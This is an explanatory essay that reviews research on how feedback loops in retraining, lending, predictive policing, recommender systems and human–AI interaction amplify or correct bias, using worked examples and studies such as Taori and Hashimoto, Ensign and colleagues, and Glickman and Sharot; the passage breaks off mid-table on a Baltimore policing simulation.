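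*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies a broader class of loops with the same structure. In each round, the new model equals the old model multiplied by a feedback strength β, plus a part that doesn't depend on the old model. In the example with 20% human labels, the next training share is 0.8 times the current one plus 16 points, so β is 0.8. The loop settles if β is between −1 and 1. If β is exactly 1, as in the last column of the table, there is no stable point, and above 1 the growth speeds up.

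Feedback can exceed 1 when a prediction changes what people do. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Hardt proves that retraining can settle even when feedback exceeds 1, provided that the training method penalises large predictions strongly enough. The result may still not treat everyone equally. If two videos would each be watched for one minute without promotion, and β is 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, ordinary retraining settles on predictions of two minutes and five minutes.

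The same mathematics can forecast the final level from very few rounds. In the example, the training share rose by 4 points and then by 3.2, so β is 3.2/4 = 0.8 and the final level is 60 + 4/(1 − 0.8) = 80%. This works only if conditions stay constant. If people's behaviour or the human labels change between rounds, as they usually would outside a simulation, the ratio reflects those changes as well as the feedback.

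### Ten rounds can take ten weeks or ten years

These formulas don't include time, so how fast the bias grows depends on how often rounds happen. In the example, the training share rises from 60% to 78% in ten rounds, which takes ten weeks if the company updates its model weekly. The same change would take ten years if a committee revised a manual guideline once a year and each revision copied earlier decisions with the same 5-point error. This is the simplest reason to expect an automated loop to amplify a bias faster than a manual process.

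But the growth per year depends on both the growth per round and the number of rounds, and the two are often linked. A company that retrains more often usually has fewer new records each time. Suppose it starts with 50,000 human-labelled records at 60%, keeps all its old data, and collects another 50,000 records over a year. The model labels 80% of the new records, again with a calibration error of 5 points. The training share is 62.0% if the company retrains once, at the end of the year, and 62.6% if it retrains every week.

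Retraining weekly instead of yearly adds only 0.6 points here, because each weekly batch is a small part of a large dataset. Frequent retraining is much more dangerous if the company discards old records, as in the table, because each round then replaces the entire dataset. In such a system, the values in the table's "human" column can also change without anyone deciding to change them, for example when more users let the model tag their pictures.

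### Three experiments

Taori and Hashimoto ran their loop on three tasks, with very different results.

The first used small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Half of the pictures showed dogs, nine times as many as any other class. The loop began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%.

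Over the same 90 rounds, the model's accuracy improved by 1.6 points with 80% model labels and by 2.4 points with 50%. Its bias grew at the same time, but a team that checked only accuracy before each release would have approved every update. Accuracy rose because the larger dataset helped the model recognise all the classes better, which outweighed the small increase in mistakes that favoured dogs.

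The bias grew so little because the calibration error was small, which is somewhat surprising for a classifier that always predicts its top choice. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with a conjecture from earlier research that a classifier trained until it fits its training data almost perfectly will behave much like a sampler. Its answers on ambiguous pictures vary from one picture to the next in roughly the proportions of the training labels. The growing dataset probably also reduced the error over time. When the researchers trained each model on only 50,000 pictures drawn from the full set, the bias grew more, though it stayed below the theoretical limit.

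The second experiment used imSitu, the photographs from the cooking result. The researchers selected activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people, about 70% on average. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half of them. In activities where men were the majority, the labels shifted toward men. Women made up 31% of the people in those pictures, but after 16 rounds the model labelled fewer than 10% of the people as women.

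The bound is useless here because the error was already 20 points at the start. It allows an output of 110% when people label half of the new pictures and 170% when they label a fifth. With a fifth labelled by people, the final model was 27 points off the data, and 20 of those points were there before any feedback. Sixteen rounds of feedback added the other 7, and would still have added 5 if people had labelled half. For a model this far off at the start, more human labels made little difference, and a better first model might have helped more.

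In the third experiment, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences from the web. The endings people had written served as the human labels. The loop began with 20,000 sentences and ran for 13 rounds, each with 1,000 human endings and 4,000 from the model. The researchers compared two ways of generating text. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the more likely candidates, so it is close to pure sampling. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and looks for the most probable complete one, so it is close to top-choice prediction.

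Taori and Hashimoto measured the share of endings that a separate program classed as toxic and the number of quotation marks, which was a sign of repetitive text. Toxicity was 23% in the human text and 14.5% in the first model's endings. In later models, it stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. They count this fall as amplification because it took the model further from the human text, although most people would welcome it.

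The difference was much larger for quotation marks. Human endings contained 0.1 on average. The model's endings rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The last figure exceeds the bound, which allows a little under five after 13 rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model alone, and with beam search nothing guarantees that later models will stay within that error.

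Taori and Hashimoto then tried a remedy based on their explanation of the first experiment. If a model that fits its training data almost perfectly behaves like a sampler, deliberately overfitting the language model should make beam search more stable. When they trained it for five times as long, the figure for quotation marks ended at 0.8 instead of 5.7.

| Method | Quotation marks, first model | Quotation marks, after 13 rounds | Coherence with the prompt | Five-token sequences found in the training data |
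|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 11% |
| Beam search, overfitted model | about 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 25% |

Overfitting as a remedy made the model much worse. In the first version of *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), it raised perplexity from 32 to 599. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The overfitted model also copied more from its training data and wrote less coherent endings. Plain sampling did better on every measure in the table, so overfitting is more useful as a test of the theory than as a practical remedy.

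The researchers also tried discarding the 20% of new examples the model was least confident about. This removed most of the growth in quotation marks but not the drift in toxicity, so fixing one bias may leave another in place. In later experiments with language models, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found little amplification in most settings, while *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that repeated training strengthened demographic associations.

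The three experiments support the theory's main prediction, that loops are more stable when the model's output resembles its training data. They are less informative about how quickly bias grows in a deployed system, because the researchers put every model-generated label back into the data, whereas people often correct a wrong tag or post only the outputs they like. The researchers also held the model's share of the labels constant, but that share could rise quickly as a product becomes popular.

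They also drew the new pictures and prompts from the same source in every round, and the model had no influence over which ones it received. That is plausible for photo tags, since people probably don't choose their pictures to suit the tagging software, but not for an employer or a police force, whose model helps decide which cases produce a record.

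## What happens when a system learns only from the cases it selected?

A lender learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only by granting it. When a borrower defaults, the default enters the lender's records and the next model gives similar applicants lower scores, but the records never show that a refused applicant would have repaid. Li and colleagues' hiring simulation had the same problem, which is known as selective labels.

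### Why more records don't correct a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender approves any group of applicants in which it expects at least 80% to repay. It expects 85% of shop owners and 75% of taxi drivers to repay, but the true figures are 70% and 90%. A thousand people from each group apply. The lender approves the shop owners, about 300 of them default, and its estimate for them falls to about 70%. It refuses the taxi drivers and so gets no repayment data on them, which means its estimate for them stays at 75% however many more apply.

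Bad luck alone can produce such an estimate. If the lender starts with ten trial loans to taxi drivers, there is a 7% chance that seven or fewer will be repaid, which would lead it to stop lending to the group. With 100 trial loans, the chance of a repayment rate below 80% is less than one in a thousand, so small groups are at greater risk. Like the employers in Lepage's model, the lender corrects its overestimates as new repayment records come in, but keeps its underestimates because it stops lending and gets no new records. Nearly all the lasting errors are therefore wrong refusals.

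Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove a more general version of this. In their setting, a tenth of applicants belong to a group that shares no features with anyone else and whose members are only slightly better than the cut-off. The model then has a fixed chance of underestimating the group at the start and never collecting another record on it, so the expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The lack of shared features matters because, if taxi drivers resemble other applicants whom the lender approves, the records on those applicants may correct the estimate.

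Rebalancing a lender's records can't help a group that has none, though practitioners often blame label imbalance, meaning that the records contain too many people who repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes a similar point about the standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples, which often fail here. These corrections typically give scarce records more weight, but a lender that refuses everyone in a group has no repayment records from that group to weight.

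Ordinary accuracy checks also miss the problem, because they cover only people with a recorded outcome. A lender that turns away thousands of good applicants may have an excellent repayment rate. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, so the apparent accuracy of a diagnostic method depends on whom they chose to test. Courts have the same difficulty with bail because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have turned up for trial.

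Less information is lost when decision-makers disagree. If loan officers apply different rules to similar applicants, some applicants whom one officer would refuse get a loan from another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops ways to use the outcomes of such loans to learn what a single officer's records can't show. A lender that replaces all its officers with one model loses this evidence.

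### An urn model of police patrols

In the lending example, the error about taxi drivers lasts but doesn't grow. An error like this can grow if the number of records influences where the system collects data next, which may happen when police use past crime records to plan patrols.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn, a container of coloured balls that mathematicians use to study processes involving chance. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for a recorded crime in B. Every day has the same steps:

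1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the area that matches its colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of that colour.

An area with 60% of the recorded crimes therefore gets about 60% of the patrols. The model assumes, in the police's favor, that officers find crime at the true rate in both areas. It also assumes that officers are not prejudiced and that their records are accurate.

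Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates. A's share of patrols will eventually settle at a level that depends on the starting records and on chance. This long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, A's share will usually end within about 10 points of 60%. The police never discover that the crime rates are equal, but they would if they chose each day's area by tossing a fair coin.

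The average long-run share in this case equals the starting share. Across many cities, such a loop would therefore copy the skew in the old records without enlarging it, though chance would push individual cities further from equality or back towards it.

Unequal crime rates change this. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give B 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, but they prove that B will end up with all of them.

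The reason is that B's higher rate counts twice. Even if the urn has reached the correct split, so that B gets 52.4% of the patrols, each of those patrols also finds slightly more crime. B's share of the new records is then

(52.4 × 11) / (52.4 × 11 + 47.6 × 10) = 54.8%

These records raise B's share of patrols, which raises its share of new records again. The same happens at every level short of 100%.

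The proof concerns the final state, which can take extremely long to reach. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and starts with 100 records in each area, B's share is only 54% after 10,000 days (27 years) and 64% after a million days. Old records slow the drift, as in the earlier example of weekly retraining, and it is much faster if the police discard them.

### What residents' reports add

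Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the model and assume they reflect the true crime rates. Their formula gives the following results for the example with rates of 10% and 11%.

| Weight on residents' reports | Weight on officers' discoveries | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
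| 1% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 90% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 52.4% (correct) |

Reports act like the human labels in Taori and Hashimoto's theory. Even a small weight on them keeps some patrols in A, but B gets more than its share unless the model gives officers' discoveries no weight. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the error is only about one point because the two crime rates are so close. The error is larger when the rates differ more, which is also when a department has the most reason to want a prediction.

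### The Oakland test

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. They took the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents and used those counts, 609 and 379, as the starting numbers of balls. For the true rates, they used estimates of drug use based on health surveys, which gave 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the first neighbourhood should get 56.7% of the patrols.

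To imitate a system that trains only on recent data, the researchers gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed in every round. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the simulation tended towards all patrols going to the busier neighbourhood. With equal weight on residents' reports, the split came much closer to the correct share but still missed it. (The formula gives about 60%.) They report similar results when no balls were removed, though the drift should then take much longer.

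They also tested PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used. It treats crimes like earthquakes, so each one temporarily raises the predicted risk of others nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are everywhere and detect every earthquake, whereas the police discover crime where they have sent officers.

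Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of patrols 300 times, with PredPol training each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its allocation fluctuated wildly from run to run instead of rising steadily to 100%, and it failed to settle on the correct share. The researchers still consider the program vulnerable to runaway feedback, but these runs are better evidence that its predictions are unreliable than that they always grow more skewed.

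### Discarding records to undo the skew

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered crimes without adjusting for how many patrols it took to find them. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of the discoveries. Whenever the officer finds a crime, they draw another ball and add the new record only if that ball has the other area's colour.

The correction removes records from an area in proportion to how often the police patrol it. Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, but A gets 90% of the patrols. Of every 100 crimes officers discover, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves about nine from each. Residents' reports don't need this correction because they don't depend on where officers patrol.

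With the correction, the Oakland urn moved to the correct share of 56.7%. PredPol's predictions were still noisy but also fluctuated around that share. A department could apply the correction without access to the program's code, since it changes only the records fed into the program.

The correction discards most of the evidence when patrols are very uneven. In the example, it kept 18 of 100 records, and with a 99 to 1 split it would keep about two. It also needs some patrols in every area, because discarding records from elsewhere can't produce records from a place officers never visit.

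The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas and that residents' reports reflect the true rates. The model leaves out deterrence, although police usually send patrols to high-crime areas to prevent crime. If patrols prevent crimes that officers would otherwise have recorded, extra patrols could lower an area's count.

The companies that sell these systems have raised a more basic objection, that their predictions don't rely on officers' discoveries. Without those discoveries in the data, the loop in the urn model disappears. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) take the objection seriously in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences in its predictions, and the company behind HunchLab, a competing product, has said that it relies on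 victims' reports. An experiment in Pittsburgh also suggests that officers may add few discoveries of their own, since 20,000 police patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests.

### When residents' reports are skewed too

However, victims don't report every crime, and the share they report differs from place to place. Akpinar and colleagues used a 2014 survey in which the chamber of commerce of Bogotá, Colombia, asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of a crime and had told the police. The reporting rate ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

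The researchers simulated about six years of crime that matched the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime, about 6% of the city. The district of Usaquén had the most victims in proportion to its population (18% in half a year) and the lowest reporting rate (13%). The model gave it only 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, a district with a reporting rate of 28%, got 26% more than it should have. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district, needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it.

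The skew in this simulation came from the reports, and it didn't grow because patrols had no effect on the data. But the result weakens Ensign and colleagues' correction, which relies on accurate reports. If two areas had equal crime but the reporting rates of Usaquén and Kennedy, a system that used only reports would send 68% of patrols to the area with the higher rate. Adding the crimes that officers discover, with the correction applied, would make the split more even, but not equal. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if the reports are skewed.

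In the simulation, dividing each district's predicted crime by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often still chose the wrong squares within the district. Fixing that would take separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Police can't just guess which areas report too little, either. American research that Akpinar and colleagues review finds no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting rate, and in one study victims were most likely to report assaults in which both the victim and the offender were Black.

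### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, predictions change which crimes the police record, but not the crimes themselves. Predictions can also change the outcome, as when a bank charges borrowers more interest because it predicts they may default, which makes them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A performative prediction can also turn out wrong because people act on it, as when drivers jam a road that a traffic app recommended as clear.

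If an organisation keeps retraining, it may eventually reach a model that produces data on which the same model is again the best fit. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable. They prove that retraining will settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes by a given amount. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is a penalty for errors. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β measures how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change. Retraining settles if the model's influence on the data is weak enough compared with how strongly training favours one best model.

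Each retraining round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. (It plays the same role as the feedback strength in Hardt's formula, which Hardt also happens to call β.)

If a model's predictions influence outcomes too strongly, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples can be pictured as traffic. An app predicts congestion on a road from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). If the prediction is below 0.5, everybody takes the road and it fills up. Otherwise, everybody avoids it and it stays empty. A model that retrains on the latest outcome will alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

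### Why a settled model can still be biased

Another of their examples, put in terms of lending, shows how settling can affect two groups. If predictions had no effect, 60% of borrowers in group A and 40% in group B would repay. But predictions determine the terms of each loan. For every percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual repayment rate moves 0.3 points in the same direction.

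A model trained on the original data predicts 60% and 40%. The resulting loan terms change the actual rates to 63% and 37%. The next model predicts those figures, and the rates move to 63.9% and 36.1%. With continued retraining, the rates settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%, widening the gap from 20 points to nearly 29.

The settled model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 64.3% of borrowers given a 64.3% chance of repaying do repay. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find no error, even though the predictions had created 9 points of the gap. Training the model for accuracy while accounting for its influence on outcomes would widen the gap, because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. By Perdomo and colleagues' formula, the model with the lowest overall error predicts 75% and 25%, which pushes the actual rates to 67.5% and 32.5%.

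The same arithmetic can also remove bias. Suppose that both groups would repay equally often, and that the predicted gap between them came only from bias in the first model. Each round would then shrink this false gap to 30% of its previous size until it vanished. Such weak feedback removes differences that the model introduced, but it enlarges those that exist independently of the model, including any that earlier discrimination caused. The correction works only if the lender keeps lending to both groups. If it refuses everyone in group B, it never sees the outcomes that would correct the bias. Refusals can also create new evidence against an applicant. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending loop in which a rejected applicant applies to other lenders, whose credit checks lower the applicant's score.

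*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples of settled models that treat groups unequally. In one, 70% of a platform's users belong to group A and 30% to group B, and the groups want opposite things. The model fits the average user, so it serves group A better, and some members of group B leave. The majority's lead grows by a fifth each round, as the gap did in the invented hiring example, and group B is gone after six rounds. The settled model then makes no errors on the users who remain.

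In the other example, applicants can improve their scores without becoming better qualified, for instance by paying for coaching. The two groups are equally qualified, but group A can afford much more coaching. To screen out coached applicants, the model raises its pass mark from 0.5 until it settles at 0.625. It then judges everyone in group A correctly, and 88% of group B. Its only errors are rejecting nearly a quarter of the qualified applicants in group B.

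### From exposure to clicks to training data

Recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or articles each user sees, can complete the cycle faster than any of the systems above. They can record a click within seconds of showing an item, whereas a lender may wait years for a default.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this process on platforms that recommend items. A model predicts how likely each user is to engage with each item, and the platform shows each user the items with the highest scores. Users can click only on what they see, and their clicks become training data. An item without clicks may be unpopular, or the platform may never have shown it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the records. Items near the top of a list also attract more clicks regardless of their quality. A group of users whose preferences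 the model predicts poorly also clicks less, and so supplies less data for improving the model.

Ranking by score can turn a tiny difference in appeal into a large difference in exposure, even if the model is perfectly accurate. If one video has a 5.1% chance of a click and another has a 5.0% chance, the ranking always puts the 5.1% video first.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated the cycle with real purchase histories from Amazon. The data covered about a million purchases in 1,561 product categories by 2,191 people who had bought something every month for five years. After an initial period of real purchases, simulated shoppers replaced the real ones. For each purchase, a shopper either picked from a recommended list or chose independently from a set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone,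 40% were the shopper's own past favourites, and 20% were new to the shopper. The researchers periodically retrained the recommender on the resulting purchases and compared several recommendation methods.

Individual shoppers bought a wider variety of items as the loop ran, mainly because medium and heavy buyers explored more. But across all shoppers, purchases became more concentrated on a few popular items under most methods. Under some methods, shoppers' purchases also became more alike.

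A recommender can increase the variety in each person's purchases while reducing it across the whole group. For example, three shoppers buy two items each, one only tea, another only coffee and the third only cocoa. A recommender persuades each of them to replace one item with the same brand of biscuits. Each shopper now buys two different products instead of one, but biscuits make up half of all sales, whereas tea, coffee and cocoa each made up a third before.

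The simulation is useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but the size of its effects shouldn't be assumed to hold in a real shop. The simulated shoppers favour popular items even when they ignore the recommender, which builds some pressure towards concentration into the design. Growing concentration also isn't always bias. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of proposed remedies, notes that a loop can also help a good product reach more people. It is difficult to tell whether an item is popular because of its quality or its exposure.

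Whether a recommender that learns from clicks adds bias depends partly on what it replaces. In a live test on a news site, *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) compared readers who got personalised recommendations with readers who got the site's usual ones. Personalisation reduced the bias towards popular articles on all three of the study's measures, because the usual system gave popularity a heavy weight.

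In theory, retraining can even recover an item's quality from clicks that mostly reflect its position. Hardt considers a platform where a click depends 90% on the ranking and 10% on the item's quality. If the platform rescales its scores to the same overall size after every round, and feedback is equally strong for all items, the ranking converges to the order of quality. This works because each round's clicks add a little information about quality, while the rescaling stops the effect of exposure from building up. But Hardt's proof assumes that every kind of item keeps some chance of appearing. A platform that shows only its top ten items learns nothing about the eleventh, just as the lender learned nothing about the taxi drivers.

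## Do human decision-makers amplify bias more slowly?

An automated loop that takes seconds can go through more rounds in a year than a committee can, but that alone doesn't show that it makes a bias worse than people would. Testing this requires giving an automated system and people the same task and the same starting bias, then comparing how much the bias grows. Few researchers have tried this, and "manual" has meant something different in nearly every attempt: strangers clicking answers on a website, a crime analyst, a judge, or even a simpler computer program.

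### One set of answers, passed to a network and to people

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, with a series of online experiments on 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the session, when they gave that answer 57% of the time, and it faded with practice.

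Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network, of a kind common in image recognition, on all 5,000 of these answers, and it labelled 65% of new arrays "more sad". They also showed 50 new people 100 of the answers each, then asked them to judge ten new arrays alone. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 53% in the original answers. The network therefore added 12 percentage points in one pass, compared with at most two for people.

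The result for the network is easier to interpret than the one for people. The second group probably shared the first group's slight tendency to see sadness, so we can't tell from their 55% whether they learned anything from the answers they saw. They also had far fewer examples than the network, although Glickman and Sharot report the same pattern in a further experiment where people and the network had identical examples.

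In the last stage, new participants worked with a partner. They first judged 150 arrays alone and showed almost no bias overall. For each of 300 more arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the partner's, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot mainly looked at participants' first answer to each array, which the partner's answer to that array couldn't have influenced. They told some participants the truth about the partner and misled others, to separate the effect of the partner's answers from that of their supposed source.

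| Who supplied the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No significant drift (51.5% on average) | No significant drift | 11% |

Both the answers and the label affected participants' bias. Those in the third row saw only the mildly biased answers of other people, yet they still drifted when they believed that the answers came from AI, so drift didn't require answers from a biased machine. Participants never ended up more biased than their source, which was at 65% for the network and 55% for people. They moved towards the network's bias, but the training step had already enlarged that bias.

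"Manual" in this experiment means a stranger's answers on a screen, without reasons, discussion or any way to appeal. The experiment also wasn't a full training loop, because nobody retrained the network on answers from the people it had influenced. A second network trained on answers that were 61% "more sad" might have given that answer well over 65% of the time, depending partly on how consistent the training answers were.

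### Why inconsistent labels turn a small bias into a large one

Only 63% of people's answers were correct, and Glickman and Sharot suspected that this noise led the network to amplify the bias. To test this, they retrained the network on labels with the same 3-point bias but different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network | Correct answers by the network |
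|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point | 96% |
| True answers, 3% of them switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points | 94% |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points | 66% |
| Random answers, 53% "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points | 50% |

The bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but when they were random, the network called every array "more sad". Random labels had no connection to the faces, so top-choice prediction gave the same answer every time.

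An invented example shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose the arrays are arranged in steps from sad to happy. People call the middle array "more sad" 53% of the time, and each step towards happiness lowers that figure by one percentage point. The labels are then evenly split three steps to the happy side of the middle, and a network that picks the most likely label will call everything up to that point sad. If people were more consistent, and each step lowered the figure by ten points, the network's boundary would be only 0.3 steps from the middle. The bias at the middle is the same in both cases, but with noisier labels it changes the network's answer for many more arrays.

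Random mistakes do little harm on their own in a large dataset, but here they obscured the real difference between the arrays, so a slight systematic bias decided the doubtful cases. Many real labels are probably closer to the third row of the table than to the second. For instance, whether an interview ends in a hire depends on much that isn't in the résumé.

The network trained on people's answers was also slightly more accurate than the people (66% against 63%). A manager who compared the two on accuracy would have picked the network, even though it had five times the bias.

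### People can amplify each other's bias too

Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (*Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*) had found a year earlier that people can amplify a bias without a model. They asked 2,400 online workers whether a picture of 100 dots contained more green or more blue. Some workers also earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered. The bonus made them want to see that colour but gave them no reason to answer differently.

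Workers who judged alone chose the bonus colour 56.2% of the time. Workers in a chain of eight-person groups, where each group saw the previous group's judgments of the same picture, chose it 61.8% of the time. Accuracy also rose, from 60.8% to 64.6%, because the earlier answers contained real information as well as bias. In a second experiment with 2,464 workers, the bias rose less, from 54% to 56.7%.

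Hardy and colleagues explain this with a formula for how likely a person is to answer "green":

log-odds of "green" = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

Log-odds are a scale on which zero means an even chance. Here k is how many of the n people in the previous group said green, and α is the weight given to their answers. The evidence in the picture is γ, and the person's own bias is β. The bias enters twice, through β and through k, because the previous group shared it. Participants in this model don't correct for the shared bias in earlier answers.

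Suppose the picture is perfectly balanced, people judging alone would say "green" 56% of the time, and α is 0.2. Ignoring chance, the next group says "green" 58% of the time and the one after that 59%, and the chain levels off just below 60%. The bias grows more slowly and then stops growing, as it does in a training loop with some human labels.

Several differences could explain why Hardy and colleagues found amplification among people and Glickman and Sharot did not. Participants in Hardy's dot experiment saw the combined answer of eight people, which is less noisy than one person's, before judging the same picture themselves. Glickman and Sharot measured answers that people gave before seeing their partner's. The bonus also sustained the bias in the dot experiment, while the bias about faces faded with practice. A workplace where everyone has the same incentive and can see what colleagues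 decided may be more like the dot experiment.

The human chain still added less bias than the network. It raised bias by an average of 5.6 points across seven groups, while a single round of training on faces raised it by 12 points. But the tasks and sources of bias differed, so this is only a rough indication that training can amplify bias more per step.

### How readily people take on a model's bias

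Working with a model makes people's decisions less independent of it. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms: one that was always correct, one that guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one whose errors were about as large but in random directions. The algorithm that guessed too high raised people's own estimates by about two points. The random one caused no significant bias, and the correct one made people more accurate. Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

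The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing these pictures. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no increase.

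A model can also move people away from a stereotype. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants made decisions first alone and then with simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. Their decisions shifted strongly toward the recommendations, and the researchers confirmed this in a replication with twice as many people per group. Using the same people's earlier decisions as the manual baseline makes the comparison clean, but it doesn't show how a bias develops over several rounds.

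Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* examines what happens immediately after people stop using the AI. Participants classified tissue samples with a system that was wrong about one type, then classified more without it. Warning them about possible errors reduced how often they went on making the system's mistake.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) connects these pieces into a loop in which biased output shapes people's decisions, and the results of those decisions become training data for the next model. The essay also argues that people have become less biased over the centuries while language models are becoming more so. The loop is plausible, and experiments support several of its links, but the essay assembles it from separate studies. Even if the effect is strong at each link, it can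 weaken over the whole loop, for example if people correct some of the output before it returns to the data. The comparison between people and models is also weak, because it sets centuries of social change against a few generations of software.

### Predictive policing against hot spots policing in Baltimore

Hot spots policing sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Predictive policing, a newer method for the same job, uses a more elaborate model to forecast where crimes will happen next. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using crime records from Baltimore.

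The older method in this study is kernel density estimation, a statistical technique that puts a small smooth bump on the map for every recorded crime and adds the bumps together. It isn't manual in the ordinary sense, because a computer repeats the calculation daily on updated records. That makes it a training loop too, with a simpler model. One version used the past month's crimes, and the other used all recorded crimes since the start of 2018. The predictive system, a version of PredPol that gives recent crimes more weight, also used all the records since then.

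The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day the method placed the officers, and a crime was more likely to be detected if more officers were in the neighbourhood (50% with one officer, 75% with two). Detected crimes were added to the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and with or without residents' reports, which covered 40% of crimes.

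They measured fairness in four ways. One measure compared the average share of police in mostly Black and mostly white neighbourhoods, and another compared police relative to crime in the same two groups. The other two used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, to measure how unevenly these quantities were spread across all neighbourhoods.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol did best. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in 62.5% of settings and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in 75%. On both neighbourhood measures it was the most even in 75% of settings, and it detected the most crimes in 87.5%. The trend over time was less favourable:

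| Share of the eight settings in which | PredPol | Hot spots, one month of data | Hot spots, long memory |
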